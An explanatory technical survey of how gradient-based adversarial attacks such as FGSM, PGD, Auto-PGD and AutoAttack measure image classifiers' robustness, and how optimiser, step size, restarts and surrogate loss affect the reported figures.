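# How reliable gradient attacks are as tests of adversarial robustness

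## What does a robustness figure from an attack measure?

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its input. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that such a network can classify a photograph correctly but misclassify an altered copy that people can't tell from the original. Researchers then proposed many defences, and others soon broke most of them. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) blamed much of this on how the defences had been tested.

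The standard test of robustness is an attack. The evaluator searches for a harmful change to each image in a test set and reports the percentage of images for which the search found none. That percentage depends on the search as well as the classifier, but results tables usually present it as a property of the classifier alone.

### The worst case over the allowed inputs

A classifier takes an image x, a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes one score for each class. These scores are called logits, written z, and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't change the answer.

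Here, the threat model means the set of changes the attacker may make to an input. Carlini and colleagues also include the attacker's goals and knowledge in the term. S(x) denotes the set of inputs that the attacker may substitute for x. Most of the tests discussed here are white-box, meaning that the attacker has the whole network, including its weights, and can compute anything from it that its owner can.

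Most threat models limit the distance between the original image and the altered one. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three distances in common use. L0 counts the pixels that changed, L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. An L∞ limit of ε therefore lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual ε is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0–255 brightness scale of an ordinary image file. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, it is 0.3.

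Real attackers have no reason to stay within an ℓ∞ ball, and Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model highly limited. They still defend its use because a precise set of allowed changes makes a claim of robustness falsifiable, and because a model that fails within such a small set will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker.

An adversarial example is an input inside the threat model that the classifier gets wrong although it classifies the original correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that stay correctly classified under attack, so an image that the classifier already gets wrong counts as an error from the start. The true value is the one that a perfect attack would leave. Let err(x′, y) be 1 if the classifier's answer for x′ differs from the correct class y, and 0 otherwise. Then:

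true robust accuracy = 1 − average over test pairs (x, y) of [ maximum over x′ in S(x) of err(x′, y) ]

The difficulty is all in the maximum. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and at ε = 8/255 each of them can take up to 17 stored levels, so the count of allowed images is a number some 3,780 digits long. Random sampling hardly helps. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion: a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing it. Average performance yields to sampling and worst-case performance does not, which is why evaluators search. (Methods that prove the exact answer exist, but they are often too slow even for modest networks.)

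### From one gradient step to PGD

The natural way to search a space this large is to follow a gradient, which lists how fast a function rises as each pixel changes. This doesn't work for misclassification itself, because the function err is 0 wherever the classifier is right and 1 wherever it is wrong. Its gradient is therefore zero everywhere except at the border, where it is undefined, so an attacker one pixel-level away from success gets the same gradient as one who is nowhere near it.

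Attacks therefore maximise a surrogate loss, a differentiable function that tends to rise as the classifier moves towards a mistake. This is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. Cross-entropy is only loosely related to whether the classifier is right. A classifier that gives the correct class 30% and seven other classes 10% each is right, with a cross-entropy of about 1.20. If it instead gives the correct class 49% and one other class 51%, it is wrong, but its cross-entropy is only 0.71.

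The oldest gradient attack in regular use takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, treated the loss near x as if it were a plane. On a plane, each pixel adds its own contribution to the loss, equal to its change multiplied by its entry in the gradient. Since no pixel may move by more than ε, the best plan is to move every pixel by the full ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

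x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes each input by ε in the direction that increases the loss. If a linear score has n inputs and weights of average size m, this shifts the score by ε·m·n, so invisible changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in the output. For logistic regression, where the loss depends on one linear score, FGSM finds the exact worst case. The error rate of one such model, trained to distinguish 3s from 7s, rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

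A deep network is not linear, and ε is often too large for the linear approximation to hold. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples and saw its error rate under FGSM fall from 89.4% to 17.9%, which would give a robustness figure of 82.1%. Three years later, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained their own networks against FGSM. At large ε, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of examples that one step can produce and had no robustness against an attack with many steps. Carlini and colleagues, Goodfellow among them, write that nobody intended FGSM as a strong test.

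The many-step attack is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although it increases the loss. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives a general form that covers most of the variants in use. For one image, the attack runs as follows.

1. Set the record, which holds the worst input found so far, to the original image x.
2. Begin a restart. Choose the surrogate loss and clear the optimiser's memory of earlier gradients.
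3. Draw a random starting point inside S(x). In an ℓ∞ ball this means adding to each pixel a random amount between −ε and ε.
4. Compute the gradient of the surrogate loss at the current point, with respect to the pixels. The weights of the network stay fixed.
5. Pass the gradient to the optimiser, the rule that turns it into a direction of movement. The simplest rule keeps only the sign of each entry. An adaptive optimiser such as Adam also uses the gradients it has already seen.
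6. Multiply that direction by the step size α and move.
7. Project. If the new point lies outside S(x), replace it with the nearest point inside. For an ℓ∞ ball, cut each pixel back to within ε of its original value, and keep it between 0 and 1.
8. Ask the classifier for its answer at the new point. If the answer is wrong, put the point in the record and stop, since the image has fallen.
9. Otherwise go back to step 4 until K steps are complete, then back to step 2, until the chosen number of restarts is used up.

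Only step 8 checks whether the classifier is wrong. Steps 4 to 6 try to increase the surrogate, and a run can keep increasing it until the last iteration without ever producing an error. Because the attack records successes as it finds them, a point that fools the classifier halfway through a run counts even if later steps would have moved away from it, and extra restarts can only add successes.

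Whoever runs the attack has to choose the optimiser, the surrogate loss, the step size, K and the number of restarts. Gowal and colleagues describe a popular early default that used the sign of the gradient, cross-entropy and a fixed step size near ε/10. In practice, step sizes varied more widely. Mądry and colleagues used steps of 0.01 on MNIST, a thirtieth of their ε, and steps of 2 on CIFAR-10, a quarter of their ε of 8 (counting brightness from 0 to 255). Later papers often applied one fixed set of values to every network, whatever its architecture.

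### An error with one direction

When PGD finds an adversarial example, anyone can verify it by checking that the altered image lies within ε of the original and that the classifier mislabels it. A failed search doesn't prove that the image has no adversarial examples, because the search may have missed millions of them. Counting such an image as robust raises the reported robust accuracy, and no shortcoming of the search can lower it, so the figure from any real attack is an upper bound on the true value.

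Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that average loss on held-out data is an unbiased estimate, whereas loss measured under an attack systematically underestimates the model's worst-case loss. They call the gap between the true worst-case loss and the measured loss the model's "obscurity" to that attack. This gap can account for the entire robustness figure. One ImageNet defence, which cleaned images before classifying them, had 75% accuracy under the kind of attack its designers had used and 0% under the attacks that Uesato and colleagues ran.

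The effect is visible even in a careful evaluation. Mądry and colleagues attacked a single MNIST network in several ways:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |

Only the last row is worth quoting as a measure of robustness, because every higher figure includes images that another row shows can be broken. There is also no reason to think that the last figure is the lowest an attack could reach.

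Sometimes a reported accuracy is too high to be plausible, which shows that the attack was too weak. An attacker who may change every pixel by up to 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, leaving the classifier to guess the original class. Mądry and colleagues noticed that an earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, using only FGSM in its evaluation.

The one-way rule assumes that the classifier gives the same answer to the same input each time. If the classifier adds random noise, an attack can record a chance success that does not repeat. The rule also applies only to the images tested. As an estimate for images in general, a figure of 45% from 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and this sampling error can make it too high or too low.

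### Several attacks on the same images

Since each attack gives an upper bound, an evaluator who runs several seems to need only the lowest figure. That is better than quoting an average, but it throws information away. Suppose two attacks, A and B, run on the same 1,000 images. A leaves 480 standing and B leaves 490. Counted image by image, the outcome is this:

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
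|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 480 | 40 | 520 |
| A fails | 30 | 450 | 480 |
| Total | 510 | 490 | 1,000 |

Of 1,000 images, 480 survived attack A and 490 survived attack B, so the lower of the two robustness figures is 48%. But B found adversarial examples for 30 of the 480 images that survived A. Only 450 images survived both attacks, so the correct figure to report is 45%. The evaluator has to keep the results for each image to calculate this, because with only the two totals, the number that survived both could be anywhere from 0 to 480.

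Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, a note on a software library for robustness tests, gave the name "attack bundling" to pooling the successes of several attacks for each image, and showed how far an evaluation without it can underestimate the error rate. Suppose there are n images and n attacks, and each attack breaks a different single image. Each attack alone shows an error rate of 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows, although the true error rate is 100%. The same reasoning applies to restarts, since twenty restarts of PGD amount to twenty attacks whose successes the evaluator pools for each image.

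In real cases the gap between the strongest single attack and the per-image result is smaller, though it varies between defences. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran four attacks, now known together as AutoAttack, on dozens of published defences. Against one CIFAR-10 defence, the two strongest attacks left accuracy at 20.44% and 32.34%, and counting only the images that withstood all four left it at 18.50%. The paper that proposed the defence had claimed 52.4%. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the best single attack left 44.28% and all four left 44.04%. Carlini and colleagues also find that the strongest single attack usually comes close to the per-image result, but they still recommend reporting the latter. It needs no further computation once the attacks have run, and nobody can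 tell beforehand which defence will show the larger gap.

Bundling does assume that the attacker can try every attack on an image before choosing which version to use. This is easy with a private copy of the network. Goodfellow notes an exception for attackers who see the image only at the last moment and have little time, but there is no reason to assume those limits in a worst-case test.

### When a search comes back empty

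How much this matters depends on how close PGD comes to a perfect attack, and for a while there was a credible argument that it comes close. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, yet their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this, they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would find significantly higher losses, which would make PGD in effect the strongest first-order attack. They added that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist, but that their experiments suggested gradient methods would have trouble reaching them.

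This evidence is narrower than the conjecture. All the runs climbed the same loss by the same kind of step, so they could agree because they share a defect. Similar losses also don't determine how many images the attack fools. In the group's MNIST table, going from one start to twenty at 100 steps still lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, so small differences between runs decided the outcome for some images.

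The conjecture has held up fairly well for the networks the group released for public attack. The public leaderboards listed accuracies under PGD with restarts of 89.62% for the MNIST network and 45.21% for the CIFAR-10 network. Gowal and colleagues lowered these to 88.18% and 44.03% by combining their strongest attacks on each image. Standard PGD has overestimated the robustness of other people's networks by far more.

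A robustness figure can be high because the network is robust or because the attack failed to find adversarial examples that exist, and the figure alone doesn't show which. Uesato and colleagues propose that the evaluator ask whether the attack would find adversarial examples if the network had them. An attack can miss them because its optimisation is poor, even if its surrogate loss is sound. Its steps may be too long to settle near a maximum or too short to reach one in the iterations allowed, or every restart may happen to begin on the wrong side of a ridge.

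An attack can also fail because of its surrogate loss. The optimiser may reach a high loss without causing a misclassification, as in the 30% and 49% example above, or it may push the input towards one wrong class when only another is reachable within the allowed perturbation.

An attack can also fail because the gradients carry no useful information. A defence that rounds pixel values makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, and one that adds noise changes the gradient's direction at each step. Researchers call this gradient masking, which means that adversarial examples still exist but the gradient no longer leads to them. Running more iterations helps little, because each one relies on the same uninformative gradients.

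## How much do the optimiser, step size and restarts change the result?

An evaluator can fix poor optimisation by adjusting the optimiser, step size and restarts, without changing the network or the surrogate loss. Better settings lower the reported robust accuracy by a few hundredths of a percentage point on some networks and by more than ten percentage points on others.

### What each optimiser does to the gradient

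The size of a gradient is a poor guide to how far the input should move, because it depends on how the network scales its logits and can change by orders of magnitude within one run. An attack that added α times the raw gradient to the image might barely move it on one network and move it across the whole perturbation ball on another. Most attacks therefore normalise the gradient first, so that α alone sets the length of each step.

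Suppose an image has only two pixels and the gradient g is (0.004, −0.001). The common optimisers give these directions at the first step:

| Optimiser | Direction | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | g | (0.004, −0.001) |
| Sign | sign(g) | (1, −1) |
| ℓ2 normalisation | g divided by its length | (0.97, −0.24) |
| Momentum with sign | sign of a running sum of gradients | (1, −1) |
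| Adam | running average of g, divided by the root of a running average of g² | (1, −1) |

The sign rule moves every pixel by the full α, however small its gradient. This suits an ℓ∞ ball, which limits each pixel's change separately. ℓ2 normalisation makes each pixel's step proportional to its gradient, so most of the movement is in the pixels with the largest gradients.

Momentum and Adam differ from the sign rule only after the first step, because they also use earlier gradients. The momentum attack analysed in *The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) adds each new gradient to a decaying sum of the old ones and moves by the sign of the total, so one stray gradient is less likely to reverse its direction. Adam also adjusts the step length for each pixel. With its usual setting, in which the running average keeps 90% of its old value at each step, Adam moves a pixel by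 about α if its gradient is steady, but by only about a twentieth of α if its gradient flips at every step. The sign rule would move the second pixel back and forth by the full α.

That may be why Gowal and colleagues found Adam the most consistent optimiser and the least sensitive to step size. They also found the sign rule more efficient in some cases, such as networks with saturating activation functions like the sigmoid.

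The effect of a step size α depends on how the gradient is normalised. A sign step changes each colour value by α. On CIFAR-10, a step with ℓ2 normalisation changes each value by only about 0.018α if it is spread evenly over all 3,072 values, which is about 55 times less. An evaluator who changes the optimiser but keeps the old α therefore also changes the effective step size, so comparing the results reveals little about either optimiser.

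PGD can be weaker than one-step FGSM if its step size is too small. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of classifiers for cybersecurity data, found this on both of its datasets with a step size of 0.01, the weakest setting in the study. PGD grew stronger as the step size increased, and overtook FGSM from about 0.05. Ten steps of 0.01 can't move any feature by more than 0.1, while FGSM covers the full ε in one step. With step size α, PGD needs at least ε/α steps to reach the boundary of the ε-ball from the original input, and twice as many to cross the ball from one side to the other.

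### Why more iterations stop helping

Steps that are too long can instead make the attack jump back and forth over the maximum. Suppose the loss is highest when a certain pixel is 1/255 brighter than it is now, and the step is 2/255. The attack overshoots by 1/255, the gradient changes sign, and the next step returns the pixel to where it started. The attack can repeat this for a thousand iterations without getting any closer.

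Tao and colleagues explain the problem by rewriting the sign rule as an ordinary gradient step:

α · sign(gᵢ) = (α / |gᵢ|) · gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient for pixel i, and α/|gᵢ| is the step size that ordinary gradient ascent would need to make the same move. Near a maximum the gradient shrinks towards zero, so this implied step size grows when it should fall. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) makes the same connection and notes that such steps can fail to converge even on convex problems, which are relatively easy to optimise. To fix this, it scales each step by the gradients accumulated so far, which turns PGD into AdaGrad, an older optimiser.

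Tao and colleagues instead cap the implied step size for each pixel so that it never increases, and they prove that the resulting attack converges. The proof assumes that the loss is concave inside the ball, so that it has a single hill, which isn't guaranteed for a deep network. Their experiments concern transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds an adversarial example on one network and tries it on another. In one experiment, the success rate of the sign rule fell from 37.1% after two iterations to 15.5% after twenty. If a white-box attack records its successes, its success rate can't fall with more iterations, though it can stop rising.

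*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) examines how PGD gets stuck in loops. With a fixed step and no momentum, PGD's next move depends only on the current point, so if it returns to a point it has already visited, it must repeat the same loop for the rest of the run. Doldo and colleagues saw this happen often on the boundary of the ℓ∞ ball. The gradient points towards a maximum outside the ball, projection pushes the input back, and the attack alternates between two points on either side of the best reachable one. Longer loops were more common on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar benchmark with 100 classes) than on ImageNet (a benchmark of larger photographs).

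Their version of PGD stores a short code for each point and stops when a code recurs, because the attack is then repeating a loop. It gives exactly the same robust accuracy as the full run, with up to 96% less computation depending on the network. Most successes come early. On an undefended ImageNet network, with a step of ε/4, the attack succeeded on half the images within three iterations. But some images on defended networks need thousands of iterations, so the evaluator can't set a low limit for every image. A loop shows only that this start will never succeed with this step size, and a shorter step or another start may still work.

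### What tuning did to three public networks

Gowal and colleagues tested how much careful tuning improves ordinary PGD. They usually start with Adam and a step size of 0.1, which they cut to 0.01 halfway through the run and to 0.001 after three quarters. Their surrogate loss is the margin loss, the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit. For the results below, they went beyond these starting settings and searched a grid of optimisers, losses and schedules for each network.

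On CIFAR-10, where ε is about 0.031, the schedule's first step size of 0.1 is over three times the radius of the ball, so a pixel with a steady gradient goes straight to its limit. The second step size is about a third of ε and the last about a thirtieth. The attack therefore starts by jumping between extreme points and ends with small corrections.

Three networks had public leaderboards to compare the result with. Two came from Mądry and colleagues, and the third used TRADES, a training method that balances accuracy on ordinary images against robustness. In the table, 100 × 50 means 100 steps from each of 50 starting points.

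| Network | Listed accuracy | Tuned PGD, smaller budget | Tuned PGD, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 89.62% (100 × 50) | 89.03% (100 × 50) | 88.21% (1,000 × 1,800) |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 45.21% (20 × 10) | 45.18% (20 × 10) | 44.51% (1,000 × 180) |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 56.53% (1,000 sign steps) | 54.05% (50 × 20) | 53.70% (1,000 × 180) |

The first two rows compare attacks with equal budgets, so they show the effect of tuning alone. On test sets of 10,000 images, the tuned attack succeeded on 59 more MNIST images and only three more CIFAR-10 images. The TRADES network lost 2.48 points, but in that comparison the budget was also divided differently between runs and steps. Twenty runs of 50 steps need 1,000 gradients per image, the same as a single run of 1,000 steps, but they start from twenty places, so some of the gain may come from the extra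 starts and not from the optimiser.

Gowal and colleagues write that the popular default of fixed sign steps on cross-entropy was suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tried over the past year. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the difference was only three images in ten thousand, but nobody could have known it was that small without tuning the attack.

More computation made PGD modestly stronger. The larger budget used 360 times as many gradients on MNIST and lowered accuracy by a further 0.82 points. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, it used 900 and 180 times as many and lowered accuracy by a further 0.67 and 0.35 points, respectively. A targeted attack with the same budget lowered accuracy more on both CIFAR-10 networks, so PGD had not reached their true robust accuracy.

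An attack's upper bound on robust accuracy holds even if the evaluator chose the best settings on the test images themselves, which would be a serious fault in training a classifier. But this tuning can distort a comparison between attacks if one received more of it than the other.

### Letting the attack set its own step

With Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein designed as part of AutoAttack, the evaluator doesn't have to choose a step size and sets only the number of iterations.

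1. Set the step size to 2ε, the full width of the ball. From any point inside, a sign step this long takes each pixel to one of its two limits after projection. The first update is an ordinary step of this kind.
2. At every later iteration, take a trial step from the current point xₖ in the direction of the sign of the gradient, and project it. Call the result z.
3. Move only part of the way to z, and add part of the previous move. With P for projection, the new point is

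 xₖ₊₁ = P[ xₖ + 0.75 · (z − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) ]

Croce and Hein use α for the weight 0.75, but elsewhere in this discussion α is the step size. The second term is momentum, which steadies the run while the steps are still very long. The attack records the point with the highest loss so far. At certain checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the last checkpoint left the step size unchanged and the highest loss has not risen since then. After halving, it continues from the recorded point.

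The first condition in step 5 detects steps that repeatedly overshoot points of higher loss. The second detects loops that the first would miss, such as one in which the loss rises for three steps and then falls back to where it began on the fourth. Exactly 75% of those steps raise the loss, yet the attack makes no progress.

APGD's first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, with a minimum of 6%. For 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At the first checkpoint, APGD keeps its step size only if at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss and the second condition doesn't apply. If it halves the step size at all eight checkpoints, the final step size is ε/128.

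With 1,000 iterations, APGD reaches its first checkpoint at iteration 220. The loss rises more slowly than in a short run but ends higher, because the attack has longer to explore before it settles. Croce and Hein compared APGD with momentum PGD at seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100, on networks from Mądry and colleagues and from the TRADES group. The fixed-step runs levelled off at a lower loss at every step size, and APGD almost always gave the lowest robust accuracy.

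Across 43 models, APGD's average lead over the best fixed setting was only one to two points, depending on the loss. Doldo and colleagues report that APGD often does no better than fixed-step PGD on the models they tested, and sometimes does worse. On ImageNet, they find that fixed-step PGD usually comes within one point of the full AutoAttack ensemble. A well-chosen fixed step can do nearly as well as APGD's automatic one. But the best choice varies between networks, and an evaluator with a new defence doesn't know it in advance, so APGD is mainly useful as protection against a bad choice.

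### What restarts can and cannot do

Whatever the step rule, some starting points lead to an adversarial example and others don't. For a given image, let q be the probability that a run from one random start succeeds. If the evaluator draws the starts independently, the probability that at least one of R runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^R

Gowal and colleagues give an example with q = 0.5, where two restarts succeed 75% of the time. Small values of q are much harder to overcome:

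| Chance per start (q) | 10 restarts | 100 restarts | 1,800 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 83.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 16.5% |

If each restart independently succeeds with probability q, an evaluator needs about 3/q restarts for a 95% chance of at least one success. That is 300 restarts for q = 1% and 3,000 for q = 0.1%. Twenty failures in a row are weak evidence that q is zero, because they would still happen about 6% of the time if q were 13%.

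Since q differs between images, a curve of robust accuracy against restarts can look flat long before the attack has broken every vulnerable image. Suppose 100 images all have adversarial examples, and q is 50% for half of them and 0.1% for the other half. On average, ten restarts break about 50 images, and ten more break fewer than one more. An evaluator might conclude that the search has converged at 49% robust accuracy, although the true value is zero. Gowal and colleagues observed that regular PGD stagnated in this way on CIFAR-10 networks and suspected that some of the remaining images had a very low q.

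When computation is limited, they suggest tuning the optimiser, loss and step size with a single start, then using the remaining computation for restarts. The formula supports this order. If each run succeeds with probability q = 1%, doubling the number of restarts R from 10 to 20 raises the overall chance of success from 9.6% to 18.2%, while settings that raise q to 10% bring it to 65.1% with R still at 10.

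Better starting points can also raise q. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) builds on output-diversified initialisation (ODI), which gives each class a random weight and takes a few steps to change the weighted sum of the logits before the attack begins. Random noise on the pixels may leave the logits almost unchanged, whereas ODI produces starting points with different logits. Liu and colleagues record which weights led to successes in the first round and favour similar ones in later rounds on the same network.

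On a CIFAR-10 defence called Feature Scatter, PGD with five random starts of 100 steps each left 52.98% accuracy. Starts from ODI lowered this to 38.56%, and a model-specific version that also learns from earlier successes lowered it to 38.08%. Almost all of the gain therefore came from choosing starts by their effect on the logits. On three other defences, the model-specific starts lowered accuracy under PGD by only 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points. Liu and colleagues found that unusual starting directions worked better against several defences, probably ones that mask their gradients. Some of these directions first raised the score of the correct class.

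### Searching for the settings automatically

Liu and colleagues combine these starts with a step size that falls from ε to nearly zero along a cosine curve. They also stop attacking the images with the lowest loss, dropping a larger share at each restart until 97% are gone, and give the remaining images more iterations. On nearly 50 defences, this Adaptive Auto Attack left robust accuracy an average of 0.1 percentage points lower than AutoAttack did, with about a tenth as many forward passes and a fifth as many gradient computations. The reduction in computation depends on abandoning images that look hard to attack. This is sensible when compute is limited, but every abandoned image counts as robust despite being among the least searched.

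*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a wider search that assembles an attack for each defence from interchangeable parts under a time limit. On 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. On the other 14, the results were similar and the attacks typically ran twice as fast. These gains can't be attributed to optimiser settings alone, because the search can also change other parts of the attack.

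The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) looks for the smallest change that causes an error, rather than searching inside a fixed ball. It shrinks the ball by a small factor whenever the current point fools the classifier and enlarges it when the point does not. One run therefore gives robust accuracy for every ε. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (Floris, Mura and colleagues, 2023) automated the choice of FMN's loss, optimiser and step schedule, and *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) is a fuller version of that work.

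HO-FMN tests 12 combinations of loss, optimiser and schedule, with 32 trial runs of each on batches of 128 images. The first eight runs use widely spread settings. A statistical model then predicts from the earlier runs which settings will give the smallest median change, and selects the next ones to try. Mura and colleagues then ran the best combinations on 1,000 fresh images for each of nine CIFAR-10 models and three ImageNet models.

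The combination that ranked first in tuning lowered robust accuracy further than FMN with its original settings, by 1.9 to 3.9 points on the CIFAR-10 models and 1.9 to 2.6 points on the ImageNet models. The gain over APGD is less clear. Mura and colleagues report that HO-FMN did better on all but two of the CIFAR-10 models, but this count compares the best of three tuned attacks on each model with the better of two APGD runs. The top-ranked combination alone beats the better APGD run on four models, ties on one and loses on four. On ImageNet, they ran only the top-ranked combination, which beat APGD on all three models by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

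Tuning one combination took about 263 seconds, against 7.5 seconds for a single FMN run on the same batch. At that rate, tuning all twelve would take about 53 minutes for each new model. That time is easier to justify for an evaluator who wants accuracy at many values of ε. On one model, a tuned attack took about 5 seconds per batch, while APGD took 18 to 20 seconds to search for the smallest change by trying one ε after another. At about 13 seconds saved per batch, the evaluator would recover the time spent tuning one combination after about 2,500 images.

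### Does Adam matter?

The tuning results also show no consistent advantage for Adam over plain gradient descent. HO-FMN ranked gradient descent with a cosine schedule first for six of the nine CIFAR-10 models, Adam first for two, and gradient descent with a different shrinking schedule first for one. On every CIFAR-10 model, the best attack using Adam or its close relative AdaMax came within 2% of the best one using gradient descent, measured by the median size of the change. One ImageNet model was a clear exception, where AdaMax needed a median change about a fifth smaller.

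This comparison barely tests Adam's ability to even out differences in gradient size, because HO-FMN takes the sign of each gradient before passing it to the optimiser. Every entry is then 1 or −1, so its square is always 1, and Adam mainly averages recent signs. The "plain" gradient descent that won also used these signs, with momentum and a shrinking step.

Other strong attacks combine normalised gradients with a shrinking step but don't use Adam. APGD uses the sign rule with momentum and halves its step size when progress stalls. Adaptive Auto Attack uses the sign rule with a cosine schedule. The recipe from Gowal and colleagues does include Adam, but it also cuts the step size a hundredfold during the run, and their leaderboard results don't separate the two effects. The evidence suggests that the gains come mainly from normalised gradients with a shrinking step, and that Adam is a convenient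 way to get part of the same benefit when the step size is badly chosen. A direct test would compare Adam with the sign rule on unprocessed gradients, using the same loss, starts and schedule, across a wide range of defences.

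## Which loss should the attack maximise?

Even if an attack finds the point in the ball with the highest loss, the classifier may still give the right answer there. Whether it does depends on the surrogate loss. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidate losses for their attack, and the margin loss did best, which is why many papers call it the CW loss. Croce and Hein later introduced the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Most evaluations now use the margin loss, DLR or cross-entropy.

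### Three losses and their gradients

Take an image that the classifier gets right, and number the classes in order of their logits. Then z₁ belongs to the true class, z₂ to the runner-up, z₃ to the class after that, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are their probabilities. Write ∇z₁ for the gradient of z₁ with respect to the pixels. Until the attack succeeds, the losses and their gradients are:

| Loss | Formula | Gradient |
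|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p₁ = −z₁ + log(sum of e^z over all classes) | p₂(∇z₂ − ∇z₁) + p₃(∇z₃ − ∇z₁) + … |
| Margin | z₂ − z₁ | ∇z₂ − ∇z₁ |
| DLR | (z₂ − z₁) / (z₁ − z₃) | [∇z₂ − (1 − r)∇z₁ − r∇z₃] / (z₁ − z₃) |

In the last row, r is (z₁ − z₂)/(z₁ − z₃), a number between 0 and 1.

The cross-entropy gradient is a sum with one term for each wrong class, weighted by that class's probability. Each term raises that class's logit and lowers the true class's. If the true class has a logit of 5 and the wrong classes have logits of 3, 1 and 0, the runner-up gets 84% of the total weight and the other two get 11% and 4%. Cross-entropy rises whenever the true class loses probability, whichever class gains it.

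The margin loss is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, so a perfect optimiser would find an adversarial example whenever one existed. But the gradient involves only the true class and the highest-scoring wrong class, so a real optimiser may use a whole run raising the score of a class that can't overtake the true class anywhere in the perturbation ball, even when a class with a slightly lower score could.

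DLR has the same sign as the margin, and its denominator makes it independent of the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein chose the denominator to favour points where the top two logits are close together and the third is well below them. A side effect is that DLR can rise without the runner-up getting closer to the true class. If the third of the four logits above falls from 1 to 0, DLR rises from −0.5 to −0.4, but the true class still leads by 2. This matters most when r is near 1, because the gradient then mostly separates the second logit from the third and hardly lowers the true class's logit.

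### When the highest loss is at the wrong point

As the earlier 30% and 49% example showed, cross-entropy can be higher where the classifier is right than where it is wrong. The margin ranks such points correctly. Suppose an attack on a three-class network can reach two points, with probabilities (true class first) of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 at the first and 0.42, 0.55 and 0.03 at the second. Only the second is misclassified, but cross-entropy is higher at the first, at 0.92 against 0.87. The margin is higher at the second, at +0.27 against −0.29.

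The range of cross-entropy values where this mistake is possible grows with the number of classes. With K classes, the classifier is certainly right if the true class has a probability above 1/2, and certainly wrong if it has a probability below 1/K. In between, cross-entropy alone doesn't determine whether the classifier is right. This corresponds to cross-entropy values from 0.69 to 2.30 with ten classes, and from 0.69 to 6.91 with a thousand. With two classes the range disappears, and cross-entropy ranks points in the same order as the margin.

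Even an attack that finds the highest possible cross-entropy can miss an adversarial example. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example with two inputs, three classes and logits of −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The original input is (0, −1), the first class is correct, and the attacker may move the input by a distance of up to 0.8. The highest cross-entropy within that distance is about 0.97, at (0, −0.2), where the logits are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the classifier is still right. Moving the same distance diagonally leads to about (0.57, −0.43), where the logits are 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57. The classifier wrongly picks the third class there, although cross-entropy is only about 0.92.

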